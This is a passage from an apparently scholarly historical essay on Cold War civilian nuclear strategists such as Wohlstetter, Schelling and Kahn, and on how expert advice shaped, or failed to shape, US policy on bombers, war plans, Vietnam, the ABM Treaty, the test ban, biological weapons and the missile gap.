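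He listed six hurdles for a retaliating force. It must operate affordably and safely in peacetime, survive the first attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the air defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. Because losses at each stage leave fewer bombers for the next, a small force that is likely to survive the first attack can be a better deterrent than a large one that is not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one country has 1,000 bombers and a surprise attack destroys 90 per cent of them. If half of the remaining 100 reach enemy territory and half of those get past its defences, 25 arrive. If another country has 300 bombers and 80 per cent survive the attack, 60 arrive with the same odds afterwards.

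The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter calculated that even if the ten bombers stood at ten separate sites in very strong shelters, each would have about one chance in a million of surviving that enemy's attack. Joseph Alsop, another journalist, thought a surprise attack was nearly impossible because SAC had at least 400 bases in NATO countries, a figure Wohlstetter said was more than ten times too high.

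Secrecy gave RAND's analysts a great advantage in any debate, because outsiders often didn't know the relevant facts. The physicist Patrick Blackett, a Nobel laureate, had based much of his optimism on the assumption that a hydrogen bomb was too big for an intercontinental missile. Wohlstetter pointed out that this was wrong, and that the truth had been secret when Blackett was writing. He admitted that secrecy was a serious obstacle to sensible public judgment.

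Some readers accepted only the parts of Wohlstetter's argument that suited them. *Air Force* magazine reprinted his article a month later with a preface by its editor, John Loosbrock. Loosbrock agreed that the force left after an attack was what mattered, and concluded that American deterrent strength must be "overwhelming". He rejected Wohlstetter's case for more conventional forces because, under current budgets, the money could only come from nuclear forces. Others disputed the argument itself. Smith (1959), a serving general, objected in *Overseas Bases in Unlimited War* that bases at home were also becoming more vulnerable to missiles, so overseas bases had not lost their value. Wohlstetter replied in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, where he called overseas bases "indispensable" and explained that he had discussed only one of their functions.

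### Schelling on bargaining and stability

Wohlstetter worked on how to make American forces safe. Schelling argued that, for the most part, the United States should want Soviet forces to be safe as well. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described two people who would both prefer to leave each other alone but may shoot because each fears that the other is about to.

In a simplified version of the reasoning, a country suffers damage *a* if it strikes first, greater damage *b* if its rival does, and none if neither strikes. If it thinks its rival will attack with probability *p*, it expects to lose *pb* by waiting and *a* by striking, so it does better to strike only if *p* is greater than *a/b*. When a first strike can destroy most of the rival's weapons, *a* is small. If *a* is 20 and *b* is 100, the country does better to strike once it thinks the chance of an attack is above 20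 per cent. If the rival's weapons would survive and retaliate, *a* might be 90, and the country would have to be more than 90 per cent sure of an attack.

Weapons that can survive an attack make both sides calmer, and weapons that threaten the other side's missiles make both more nervous, even when the country that has them wants peace. Strategists came to call this idea stability. It gave them a reason to favour arms control between enemies, and American officials later used the idea to argue for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

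Schelling also argued that threats are a form of bargaining, and that they work best when the opponent still has something to lose. A country that has destroyed all of its enemy's cities can no longer influence the enemy by threatening to destroy them. *Arms and Influence* (1966) extended this argument to limited violence, which could warn an opponent that worse would follow.

On the podcast Horns of a Dilemma (2026), the historian Francis Gavin pointed to contradictions between Schelling's work on arms control and his work on coercion, and argued that people often invoke "strategic stability" without defining it. Stability requires both sides to accept that they are vulnerable. But the United States had also promised to defend its allies, if necessary by using nuclear weapons first, and that promise is more believable from a country that can limit the damage it would suffer.

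### RAND's analysts in McNamara's Pentagon

The strategists had little influence on President Eisenhower. This changed in January 1961, when John F. Kennedy made Robert McNamara, the president of Ford, his secretary of defence. According to RAND's essays, McNamara had just read *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age*, by RAND's Charles Hitch and Roland McKean. He put Hitch in charge of the Pentagon's budget and brought in Enthoven and Rowen. In the terms of Peter Haas's theory of expert influence, members of the expert community had moved into the institution.

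Until then, each armed service had largely decided how to spend its own share of the money. Hitch's staff grouped spending by purpose, so McNamara could compare, for example, the Air Force's missiles with the Navy's missile submarines as two ways of doing the same job. The question then became how much an extra weapon would add.

Enthoven and Wayne Smith give the best-known example in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), their account of those years. They estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads reaching the Soviet Union would destroy 76 per cent of its industry and kill 30 per cent of its people. Doubling the number to 800 would raise those shares only to 77 and 39 per cent. McNamara used calculations like this to resist military requests for larger forces.

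The analysts lost some of these arguments and deserve only part of the credit for those they won. McNamara reduced the B-70, an expensive supersonic bomber, to a few prototypes despite Air Force protests, but Eisenhower had already tried to do the same without the analysts. McNamara settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles, far fewer than SAC wanted. Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) traces that number mostly to bargaining among the White House, the Pentagon, the Air Force and Congress. A small force was also hard to defend politically because Kennedy had campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, which turned out not to exist.

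The budget system outlasted McNamara by decades and is probably the strategists' best-documented achievement. It dealt more with how the government compared weapons than with what it planned to do with them.

### The war plan

A few weeks before Kennedy took office, the military finished the first plan to combine all American nuclear forces. A planning staff at Strategic Air Command (SAC) headquarters in Omaha, led by SAC's commander, wrote the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, or SIOP-62. If the United States had time to prepare its whole force, the plan called for sending more than 3,000 nuclear weapons against about 1,000 aiming points in the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe.

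The plan sharply contradicted Schelling's ideas. It called for destroying cities and military targets together in one continuous attack, which would leave the Soviet Union with little reason to hold back and few leaders to bargain with. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Kennedy in a September 1961 briefing that the planners had designed the attack to be carried out as a whole, and that leaving out any category of target would make it less effective. The political scientist Scott Sagan published the text of the briefing in 1987.

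McNamara's civilians tried to change this. They asked for separate options in the next war plan, including attacks on Soviet forces that would spare cities at first. William Kaufmann of RAND had developed that idea in briefings to the Air Force, and he helped write the speech McNamara gave in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in June 1962 to announce it. The new plan contained several options, but all of them were still enormous, and in 1974 Richard Nixon had to order planners to prepare smaller ones.

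The Ann Arbor policy did not last long as the government's public position. The Air Force cited it as a reason to buy more missiles, since an attack on Soviet forces would need many, and the Soviet Union could read it as preparation for a first strike. McNamara soon preferred to talk about "assured destruction", the ability to devastate Soviet society after any attack. The civilians had changed the government's stated policy twice in a few years, but the targeting plans in Omaha changed much more slowly and still aimed a large share of the weapons at military targets.

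### Graduated pressure in Vietnam

The bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968 looks like a case of theory turning directly into policy. The United States began with limited targets and gradually increased the pressure, hoping that the government in Hanoi would stop supporting the war in the South to avoid further escalation. John McNaughton, who helped plan the campaign as an assistant secretary of defence, was a friend of Schelling's.

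Kaplan describes a conversation in which McNaughton asked Schelling what the bombing should aim to achieve. The two men struggled to name anything that North Vietnam could stop doing quickly, that the United States could observe, and that North Vietnam would not simply resume later. Schelling firmly advised only that the bombing should not last more than about three weeks, because if it had not worked by then it would not work at all. The government took up his general idea but ignored his advice on how to apply it, and the bombing went on for more than three years.

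Bruce Kuklick, the historian who doubts that strategists had much influence over policy, sees Vietnam as their worst failure. A review in *Origins* of his 2006 book, *Blind Oracles*, outlines his explanation. Kennedy's advisers believed that their careful, step-by-step pressure had made the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba in 1962, whereas Kuklick thinks the Soviet leaders had been bluffing. The advisers then tried the same method in Vietnam, against a very different opponent. Most officials also didn't know that Kennedy had secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, so the lesson they drew from Cuba didn't account for that concession.

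But President Johnson had political reasons to bomb gradually. China had entered the Korean War when American troops approached its border, and he feared it would intervene in Vietnam too. He thought the faster, heavier campaign that the Joint Chiefs wanted was too dangerous, and withdrawal seemed politically impossible to him. He might well have chosen gradual bombing even if nobody had written about coercion. The theory gave officials a reason to believe that this compromise could also win.

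### Did the strategists only justify what others had decided?

Kuklick uses Vietnam to support a wider argument that strategists mostly supplied reasons for policies that politicians and officers had chosen on other grounds. In the 1950s, he argues, the Air Force generally ignored RAND unless its work supported a bigger budget. In the 1960s the experts had jobs in government, but they understood their problems no better than earlier decision-makers had understood theirs. After Vietnam they used their theories to explain why the failure was not their fault. Kuklick still wants governments to keep their experts, because the alternative is to leave decisions to "habit, authority, or chance".

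His account fits Loosbrock's preface and the Air Force's sudden enthusiasm for the Ann Arbor policy. It fits the base study less well. That study concluded that the Air Force's plan was dangerous, and the 1956 report expressly took no position on whether the country needed more B-52s. The historians of this period also have different allegiances, which matters when they disagree. RAND's staff wrote the accounts that give the study the most credit. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski 2009), a collection by admirers of Wohlstetter and his wife Roberta, quotes the political scientist Richard Rosecrance's judgment that probably no civilian analyst had more influence than Wohlstetter in the nuclear age. It also quotes Paul Warnke, Jimmy Carter's arms control director, who thought Wohlstetter believed in learning how to fight with nuclear weapons. Warnke said he had never met a general or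 admiral who shared that belief.

Brodie became one of the sharpest critics of his own profession. In 1949 he had called for strategy to become a science and to learn its methods from economics. In 1971 he published an article in *Foreign Policy* titled "Why Were We So (Strategically) Wrong?" He still thought the new methods were good for choosing between weapons. But in *War and Politics* (1973) he complained that many who used them had little political sense and knew little diplomatic or military history, so they were poor judges of whether a war was worth fighting. He also came to think that the balance of terror was not delicate, because no sane leader would gamble on a first strike working perfectly.

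### What the numbers left out

Other critics objected to the methods themselves. Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician who worked on game theory, argued in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) that strategists were misusing it. To calculate the best choice, an analyst needs a probability for each outcome and a value for how good or bad it is. Nobody can measure the probability of nuclear war, and putting a value on millions of deaths is a moral judgment. The analyst therefore has to choose these numbers, and the calculation only shows what follows from them.

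Rapoport also drew a different lesson from game theory than strategists had. In the prisoner's dilemma, two countries may each be better off arming, whatever the other does, yet if both arm, both are worse off than if neither had. Neither country can solve this problem by calculating its own advantage more carefully.

The political scientist Philip Green made a related charge in *Deadly Logic* (1966), arguing that deterrence theorists presented political opinions as technical findings. RAND's 1956 report is a good example. Its case for urgent spending depends on how willing Soviet leaders would be to gamble on a surprise attack. A footnote supports this case by citing the Japanese planners who went ahead at Pearl Harbor although most of them put the odds of success slightly below even. This is a reasonable historical argument about how governments behave, but the report's detailed calculations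 about warning times and shelters do not strengthen it.

Kahn was the best-known target of moral criticism. His *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) included a table of possible outcomes for the United States, from two million dead and one year of economic recovery to 160 million dead and a century of recovery. He called these "tragic but distinguishable" and argued that the differences mattered. Kahn was surely right that two million deaths are better than 160 million, but his critics feared that a government used to such tables would find nuclear war easier to contemplate. Kahn used the argument to press for civil defence, with limited success. The Kennedy administration promoted fallout shelters in 1961, but Congress never paid for the large national system he wanted.

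The critics were less convincing when they blamed game theory for RAND's practical advice. R-266's summary compares costs and losses, and the closest it comes to game theory is the suggestion that bombers should use their refuelling bases unpredictably. Quantification also corrected some bad arguments, such as Alsop's. The critics had a stronger objection to what the analysts chose to count. R-266's summary measures bombers, dollars and Soviet factories but gives no figure for the people living near the factories. McNamara's staff treated killing another 9 per cent of the Soviet population as a small gain for 400 extra warheads.

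### Where their influence was strong and where it was weak

In a recent article, Thomas Fraise, a scholar of nuclear politics, notes that whether the strategists directly affected war planning remains in dispute. He argues that they mainly created a way of talking about deterrence, which he calls a "script", that made it seem understandable and manageable. Nobody can observe deterrence working, because a war may fail to happen for many reasons. The script gave officials a sense of control by connecting steps they could take, such as protecting bombers, to the result they wanted.

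Fraise takes seriously the old joke that the strategists were wizards. Like magicians as anthropologists describe them, they worked in secret, practised a craft that few people understood, and stood between two worlds, the military and the universities. Their rituals of analysis hid an uncertainty that nobody could remove. Wohlstetter's exchange with Blackett shows how much authority the secrecy could give them.

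The comparison works better for some of their claims than for others. Whether a bomb would wreck a parked aircraft was an engineering question. Vick and Ashby describe how the military placed aircraft at various distances from nuclear tests in the 1950s and measured the damage, and RAND's analysts drew on the results. But no test could show whether the Soviet leadership would attack if it thought the odds were good enough. The strategists' skill with engineering questions made people more willing to trust them on questions that couldn't be tested. Wohlstetter, at least, offered little comfort. He wrote that deterrence in the 1960s was "neither assured nor impossible". But he also listed things to do about it, which a government facing a danger it can't measure may want more than reassurance.

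The strategists had the most influence over the language of nuclear policy. Officials who had never read R-266 learned to ask whether a force could survive a first strike, and both supporters and opponents of new weapons argued in terms of stability. The strategists also strongly influenced how the Pentagon compared weapons, because McNamara gave them the authority to make those comparisons. They influenced how the United States protected its bombers and missiles more slowly, and that influence is hard to separate from the effect of a growing Soviet arsenal.

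Civilian strategists had much less say over how many weapons the country bought or where it aimed them. On those decisions they had to compete with Congress and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the target lists. They also had little control over how others used their ideas, as Thomas Schelling found with Vietnam.

Civilian strategists had the least influence on what nuclear weapons were for. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S. and Russian Nuclear Concepts, Past and Present* notes that the classic writings on deterrence hardly explain why the United States would threaten nuclear war over the status of a city deep in enemy territory. American presidents made that threat over West Berlin because they had promised to defend West Germany and feared what it might do, including building its own bomb, if it stopped believing them. RAND's analysts could advise them on how to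 make the threat more credible, but the promise predated the analysts' involvement.

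## When has expert advice improved security policy?

Civilian strategists did little to change American war plans, but experts had more success persuading the United States to limit or give up particular weapons and tests. The usual examples are the 1963 partial ban on nuclear tests, the 1969 renunciation of biological weapons and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Scholars have studied the experts' part in the 1972 treaty most closely.

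### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) is an interceptor that destroys incoming warheads. The Soviet Union paraded what looked like one in November 1964, and the US Army wanted to build its own. A group of American scientists and strategists claimed that if either country defended its cities this way, both would be in more danger. They were applying Schelling's argument that each side is safer when the other's weapons can survive an attack.

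Suppose two rivals have 1,000 warheads each, and 200 of either side's would survive a surprise attack. Without defences, the attacked country can fire all 200 back, which should be enough to deter the attack. Now one country builds 150 interceptors that can each stop one warhead. They would hardly help if the rival attacked with everything, because 850 warheads would still arrive. But if the defended country strikes first, its interceptors face only the 200 survivors, and just 50 get through. Both governments know this, so in a crisis both have more reason to strike first.

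The rival will also want to restore its ability to land 200 warheads. With 150 interceptors in the way, it now needs 350 warheads to survive an attack. If only a fifth of its force survives, it has to own 1,750, which is 750 more than before. The bigger force would look like preparation for a first strike.

Engineers could check part of the case against anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defences. In 1968 the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin explained in *Scientific American* how an attacker could defeat the planned American system with cheap decoys, or by blinding its radars with nuclear explosions. There was also some evidence that defences led to more warheads. George Rathjens, a defence analyst, told Soviet scientists in December 1967 that American missiles with multiple warheads were a response to Soviet ABM work, although he thought the United States might be overreacting. One of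 the Soviet scientists disagreed that ABM work was the cause. Nobody could test whether defences would make a leader more likely to shoot first in a crisis.

*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces the argument to an American epistemic community, which it describes as several factions that agreed enough to oppose the same rivals. Many of its physicists had learned to advise the government in wartime laboratories and then in "summer studies", for which the military gathered academics to work on a single problem. One early study, Project Charles, concluded that the country could and should defend itself against Soviet bombers. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer, changed his mind about defence in 1957, when a study he was helping to run for Eisenhower convinced him that nothing could really protect Americans in a nuclear war.

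In 1960, another summer study and seminars at Harvard and MIT turned these ideas into a theory of arms control. The journal *Daedalus* devoted an issue to it that autumn, and an expanded book version sold out its first printing of 20,000 copies. Kennedy then made Wiesner his science adviser and in 1961 created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which gave the theory a permanent base in government. Adler notes that most senior officers still found the theory odd, because it seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not target Soviet missiles or defend its own cities.

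According to the physicist Herbert York's memoir, *Making Weapons, Talking Peace* (1987), President Johnson asked his current and former science advisers and Pentagon research directors at a meeting in January 1967 whether a defence against a Soviet attack would work and whether he should build one. They all said no. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, agreed with them. The experts helped to prevent a large system, but that September McNamara announced a smaller one, Sentinel, to protect the country against China.

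#### How the argument reached Moscow

The Pugwash conferences had brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War since 1957. At the January 1964 conference in Udaipur, India, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on how missile defence would affect the arms race. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* reviews the evidence the political scientist Matthew Evangelista collected on what happened next. The head of the Soviet delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical that January and more sympathetic later in the year, after further informal meetings. Two Americans who met him before and after the change attributed it to those meetings.

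Some of these meetings belonged to a smaller Soviet-American study group, which first met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June 1964. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *RG XXI-B*, the Ford Foundation helped pay for it and the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty chaired the American side. The members were only partly independent of their governments. Before a trip to Moscow in December 1967, the Americans met officials from ACDA and the State Department, and *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967) records that nearly all of them thought the most useful result would be getting the Soviet Union into official talks.

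The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, a confidential record of the three days in Moscow, shows how the Americans made their case. Doty explained that each side would judge the other's weapons cautiously and overreact, so both would spend more and end up less secure. Ruina compared the arms race to a ratchet that moves only forwards. Wiesner said he had once favoured cutting each side to 100 to 200 missiles, and that at that level an ABM system would be "extremely unsettling". The Soviet scientists welcomed the idea of limiting offence and defence together, but they also wanted to talk about Vietnam, which one of them called a great gulf between the two sides.

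American officials made the same argument directly. At the Glassboro summit in June 1967, McNamara tried to persuade the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin. McNamara recalled Kosygin replying that defence was moral and offence immoral. The Soviet government agreed to talks a year later. In *Arms Control Physics* (1989), von Hippel credits two senior Soviet scientists from the Moscow meeting, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, with helping to persuade their government.

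#### Did the argument produce the treaty?

In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty limiting each country to two ABM sites, later reduced to one. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, doubts that the theory of stability explains the treaty. Nixon wanted an ABM system, largely to bargain with, but the war in Vietnam had turned many Americans against military spending. In August 1969 the Senate approved the first stage of his system, Safeguard, only because the vice president broke a tie. By late 1970 Nixon had little to show for his foreign policy and needed a success. He told Congress, much as the arms controllers would have, that the agreements reduced the causes of fear, but he privately shared many of his critics' doubts.

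The Pentagon's behaviour supports Cameron. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) reports that Defence Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy wanted twelve Safeguard sites and expected American technology to be better than anything the Soviet Union could build. They began to support strict limits in late 1969, when they saw that Congress would pay for only two sites, because they wanted to hold the Soviet Union to the same number. When Congress seemed willing to pay for four, the Pentagon began asking for a four-to-one advantage. Officials at ACDA and the State Department wanted to ban ABMs because they thought them dangerous, so Nixon could satisfy both them and the Pentagon with one treaty.

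However, experts played some part in forming Congress's view of ABM. Scientists testified against Safeguard in detail, and Herman Kahn, who supported missile defence, complained that about 90 per cent of the scientists who spoke publicly on the subject opposed it. Senators also heard from suburban voters who did not want nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes, and it is hard to say whether the scientists or the voters influenced them more.

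There is less evidence about the Soviet decision. Adler lists several other motives, including fear of American technology, the wish for recognised equality with the United States and the hope of saving money. Rani thinks two explanations are about equally likely. Soviet leaders may have already decided that missile defence would not work, in which case they gave up little and didn't need the scientists' argument. Or some may still have believed in it, in which case the argument was crucial. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) judge that Pugwash arguably changed the climate of opinion in which governments made policy and may have influenced policy directly.

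The experts' clearest contribution was the idea of limiting defensive weapons. Two governments that only wanted to save money or improve relations could have limited many other things, and few people would have thought to start with defenses. Once the option existed, leaders took it mostly because of cost, the Senate and their wish for an agreement.

The treaty did not slow the arms race as much as the argument implied. The United States carried on with multiple warheads even after the treaty limited the Soviet defences they were meant to get past, and the Soviet Union soon built its own. Cameron explains that American leaders also wanted a technical lead to reassure their allies and win over conservatives at home. Multiple warheads made a first strike more tempting, because one missile could threaten several of the enemy's. In 1985 Schelling complained that arms control had "gone off the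 tracks" by counting weapons and ignoring such changes.

The idea outlasted the treaty. After Ronald Reagan proposed a new missile defence in March 1983, a group of Soviet scientists wrote to their American colleagues to ask whether they still thought such a system couldn't work, as von Hippel recalled in Physics Today. But Laird's Pentagon had insisted on a clause that let either country withdraw from the treaty, and the United States did so in 2002.

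Rani seems right to conclude that the treaty probably prevented few deployments, since neither country was close to an effective defence in 1972, but that the scientists gave good advice based on what they knew in the 1960s. The treaty also made later negotiations easier, which may have mattered more than the limits themselves.

### The Partial Test Ban

The campaign against nuclear testing began with concern about radioactive fallout. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Scientists such as the chemist Linus Pauling warned that fallout from such tests would cause cancers and birth defects around the world. Researchers could at least check whether people had been exposed. A group in St Louis collected children's baby teeth and found that levels of strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions,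 had risen steeply in the teeth of children born during the years of heavy testing.

President Eisenhower had to know whether the Soviet Union could cheat on a nuclear test ban. Until late 1957 he heard mostly from the Atomic Energy Commission and the weapons laboratories, which opposed a ban. In June 1957 Edward Teller and two colleagues told him that a few more years of testing would produce "clean" bombs with almost no fallout. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October, Eisenhower set up the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), chaired by James Killian of MIT. Its members understood the physics as well as Teller did, and in the spring of 1958 they advised Eisenhower that monitors could detect most violations and that a ban would preserve the American lead in warhead design.

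#### The Geneva Conference of Experts

Eisenhower and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to let scientists settle how to detect nuclear tests before diplomats discussed a treaty. Experts from eight countries, four from each side of the Cold War, met in Geneva in July and August 1958. They agreed on a network of about 170 land stations and ten ships. They thought it had a good chance of detecting explosions down to five kilotons, about a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb, if inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a treaty and to suspend American tests for a year.

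The underground part of this estimate rested mainly on a single American test of 1.7 kilotons. When the United States set off larger underground explosions that October, the tremors were weaker than the experts had expected, which made them harder to tell from earthquakes. In January 1959 PSAC announced that identifying underground tests was harder than the Geneva experts had thought, and that the network they had designed would be reliable only down to about 20 kilotons. Soviet negotiators suspected that the Americans were looking for an excuse to back out.

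RAND's Albert Latter then calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity, which might weaken the signal by a factor of as much as 300. Supporters of a ban doubted that anyone could dig such a hole in secret. Latter was right in principle, since a small American explosion in a Mississippi salt cavity in 1966 produced a signal about 70 times weaker than normal. But he could not show that the Soviet Union would go to so much trouble for a few small tests.

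After 1959 the two sides argued increasingly about how many inspections each country would accept. The Soviet Union regarded foreign inspectors as spies. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three visits a year because he believed that American go-betweens, including Wiesner, had told Soviet contacts that Kennedy would accept about that many. Wiesner denied it. Kennedy was asking for eight to ten and later came down to seven. Khrushchev said he had used up political capital at home to make the offer and felt cheated. Informal contacts between scientists probably helped with missile defence, but here they did serious damage to the negotiations.

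#### What the treaty changed

In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators stopped trying to ban underground nuclear tests and agreed in less than two weeks to ban the rest. The treaty covered tests in the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans, which governments could detect from outside the testing country. Several years of expert work on detection had therefore largely determined what the treaty banned.

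The treaty's timing owed more to politics. Cameron, following the historian Marc Trachtenberg, treats the treaty as part of a wider settlement over Germany after the Cuban missile crisis. Giving up tests in the air would make it much harder for West Germany to develop a bomb, which the Soviet Union badly wanted to prevent. Both sides also understood that West Berlin would be left alone. Public anger about fallout gave both leaders another reason to act. Experts couldn't have produced these conditions, but without their work the negotiators would have had little idea which tests they could ban without inspectors.

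The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, although France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. It did much less to control arms. Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground tests to win the support of the military chiefs, and McNamara told the Senate that the treaty might even increase the American lead. Both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before. India, which had joined the treaty, exploded its first nuclear device underground in 1974.

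Some officials soon thought the government had been too strict about detection. An official history by the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency records a proposal, made after Khrushchev's fall in October 1964, to try again for a complete ban. Its author argued that, with better intelligence and seismology, the United States could probably relax its demands "without jeopardy to our security". The superpowers did not sign a treaty banning all tests until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

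Teller and Latter were right that small secret tests could go undetected, but policymakers gave this problem more weight than the larger one of continued legal testing. A few small secret tests would probably have mattered less than the hundreds of legal tests that followed, some of which produced the compact warheads for multiple-warhead missiles. Scientists could estimate the smallest explosion a monitoring network would detect, but they had no special authority on how much risk of cheating was acceptable, which participants in the debate often treated as a technical question too. PSAC's advice improved policy, mainly by giving Eisenhower an alternative to the laboratories' view, and the treaty reduced radioactive fallout. The treaty's supporters had hoped it would lead quickly to a complete ban, but it may have made one less urgent by moving tests underground.

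### The renunciation of biological weapons

The United States had been developing biological weapons since the Second World War, and by the 1960s it had stocks of anthrax, tularaemia and several other agents. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist, learned about the programme when he spent the summer of 1963 at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and visited the Army's laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland. He later recalled that when he asked an officer why the country needed such weapons, the officer said they were much cheaper than nuclear ones. Meselson thought this was a reason to get rid of them. He reasoned that the United States already had nuclear weapons, so it gained little from a cheap way to kill large numbers of people, and developing one would show poorer countries and terrorists how to do the same.

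Officials could check whether the biological weapons worked, because the military had tested them. In trials over the Pacific in 1964 and 1965, aircraft released clouds of bacteria that infected caged monkeys on barges many miles downwind. Officials had no such test for Meselson's prediction that others would copy American methods.

Pugwash's newsletter (1967) announced a meeting of its study group on biological warfare. Meselson helped organise a petition, signed by about 5,000 American scientists, asking President Johnson to review the country's policy on chemical and biological weapons. But his best route into government was through Henry Kissinger, whom he knew from Harvard and who became Nixon's national security adviser in January 1969.

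In May 1969, Nixon ordered a review of chemical and biological weapons policy at the request of Defense Secretary Melvin Laird, who was worried about Congress. About 6,000 sheep had died in 1968 near an Army site in Utah where nerve gas had been tested, and legislators were threatening to restrict chemical and biological weapons together. Giving up biological weapons might protect the chemical weapons that the Pentagon valued more. During the review, the biologist Matthew Meselson sent Kissinger a paper arguing for renouncing biological weapons, and a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee separately recommended ending the offensive biological programme.

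Many officers were not attached to biological weapons in any case. Victims would take days to fall ill, so the weapons were no help in battle, and a change of wind could carry the agent to friendly troops. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of retaliating in kind, but Nixon thought nuclear weapons were already a better deterrent. His speechwriter William Safire remembered him saying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em."

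On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited the programme to defensive research. He did not decide whether to renounce toxins, which are poisons that living things produce but that chemists can sometimes make artificially. The Army wanted to keep them. Meselson sent the White House another paper, in which he argued that toxins should be treated like germs, and in February 1970 Nixon renounced toxins however they were made. The toxin decision is the best evidence of Meselson's influence, because few people outside government had an opinion about toxins and Nixon chose Meselson's recommendation over the Army's.

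Meselson probably had less influence on the larger decision. Britain had given up its own offensive programme in the 1950s without his help, and in 1968 it proposed an international ban. *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), Jonathan Tucker's history of the decision, credits protests and congressional pressure as well as scientists. Meselson's particular contribution was to argue that the weapons were dangerous to the United States because they were cheap and could work. Officials found it easier to say that the weapons had little military use, which was less accurate but implied that the armed forces were giving up less.

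#### The secret Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. American officials accepted this partly because they had already decided to give up their own biological weapons and thought such weapons had little value. Soviet leaders disagreed, and soon after signing they greatly expanded their own programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

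Experts also helped bring this about. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes how the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, pressed the leadership to apply genetic engineering to weapons. Soviet biology was far behind the West's after decades of political interference, and military money was a way to rebuild it. Many Soviet officials also assumed the Americans had lied about closing their programme.

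In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The biologist Matthew Meselson, whom the American government consulted, found that explanation plausible for years and said so publicly. When Russia allowed him to investigate in 1992, he and his colleagues mapped where the victims had been on one day and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. The team published its finding in *Science* in 1994, which settled the question and showed that his earlier view was wrong.

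Meselson may have been slow to suspect the Soviet Union partly because he had argued for the disarmament policy it was violating. His advice that Nixon give up the weapons holds up well despite the violation, because American germ weapons would have added little to nuclear deterrence, and Soviet leaders expanded their own programme while believing that the United States still had such weapons. Officials made a worse mistake afterwards, when they concluded that because the United States did not want these weapons, it was not worth checking whether other countries had them.

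## When has expert advice led security policy astray?

Experts have also encouraged the United States to arm against dangers much smaller than they believed and to pay for a weapon that never worked. The best-known examples are the "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961, the Team B exercise of 1976 and the X-ray laser of the 1980s.

The missile gap and Team B involved threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence supports. This can happen without anyone lying. An analyst who misses a real threat can expect an inquiry, but one who warns of a threat that never appears can say that the warning worked. When evidence is thin, a high guess is therefore safer for the analyst's career, and organisations that would gain from a bigger threat have reason to repeat it. Circular reasoning can then make the guess look like a finding. In 2004, the political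 scientist Chaim Kaufmann wrote that American officials making the case for invading Iraq had treated Saddam Hussein's hostility as evidence that he had forbidden weapons, and the supposed weapons as evidence of his hostility.

### The missile gap

American attachés counted 28 Bisons, a new long-range bomber, at a Moscow air display in July 1955. Air Force intelligence assumed this was about half the fleet. In 1956 the intelligence agencies jointly predicted that the Soviet Union could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States within four or five years. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's CIA collection on the period, reprints Fred Kaplan's account of where the number came from. American targeting studies had shown that the Soviet Union would need about 500 bombers to destroy everything analysts assumed it wanted to destroy. The forecast therefore relied on an assumption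 about Soviet aims that it then seemed to confirm.

Economists at the CIA found the mistake by studying the numbers on the bombers' tails. These ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was therefore building bombers in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. The agencies were still arguing about this when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence then dropped its forecast of 500 bombers and forecast 500 missiles instead.

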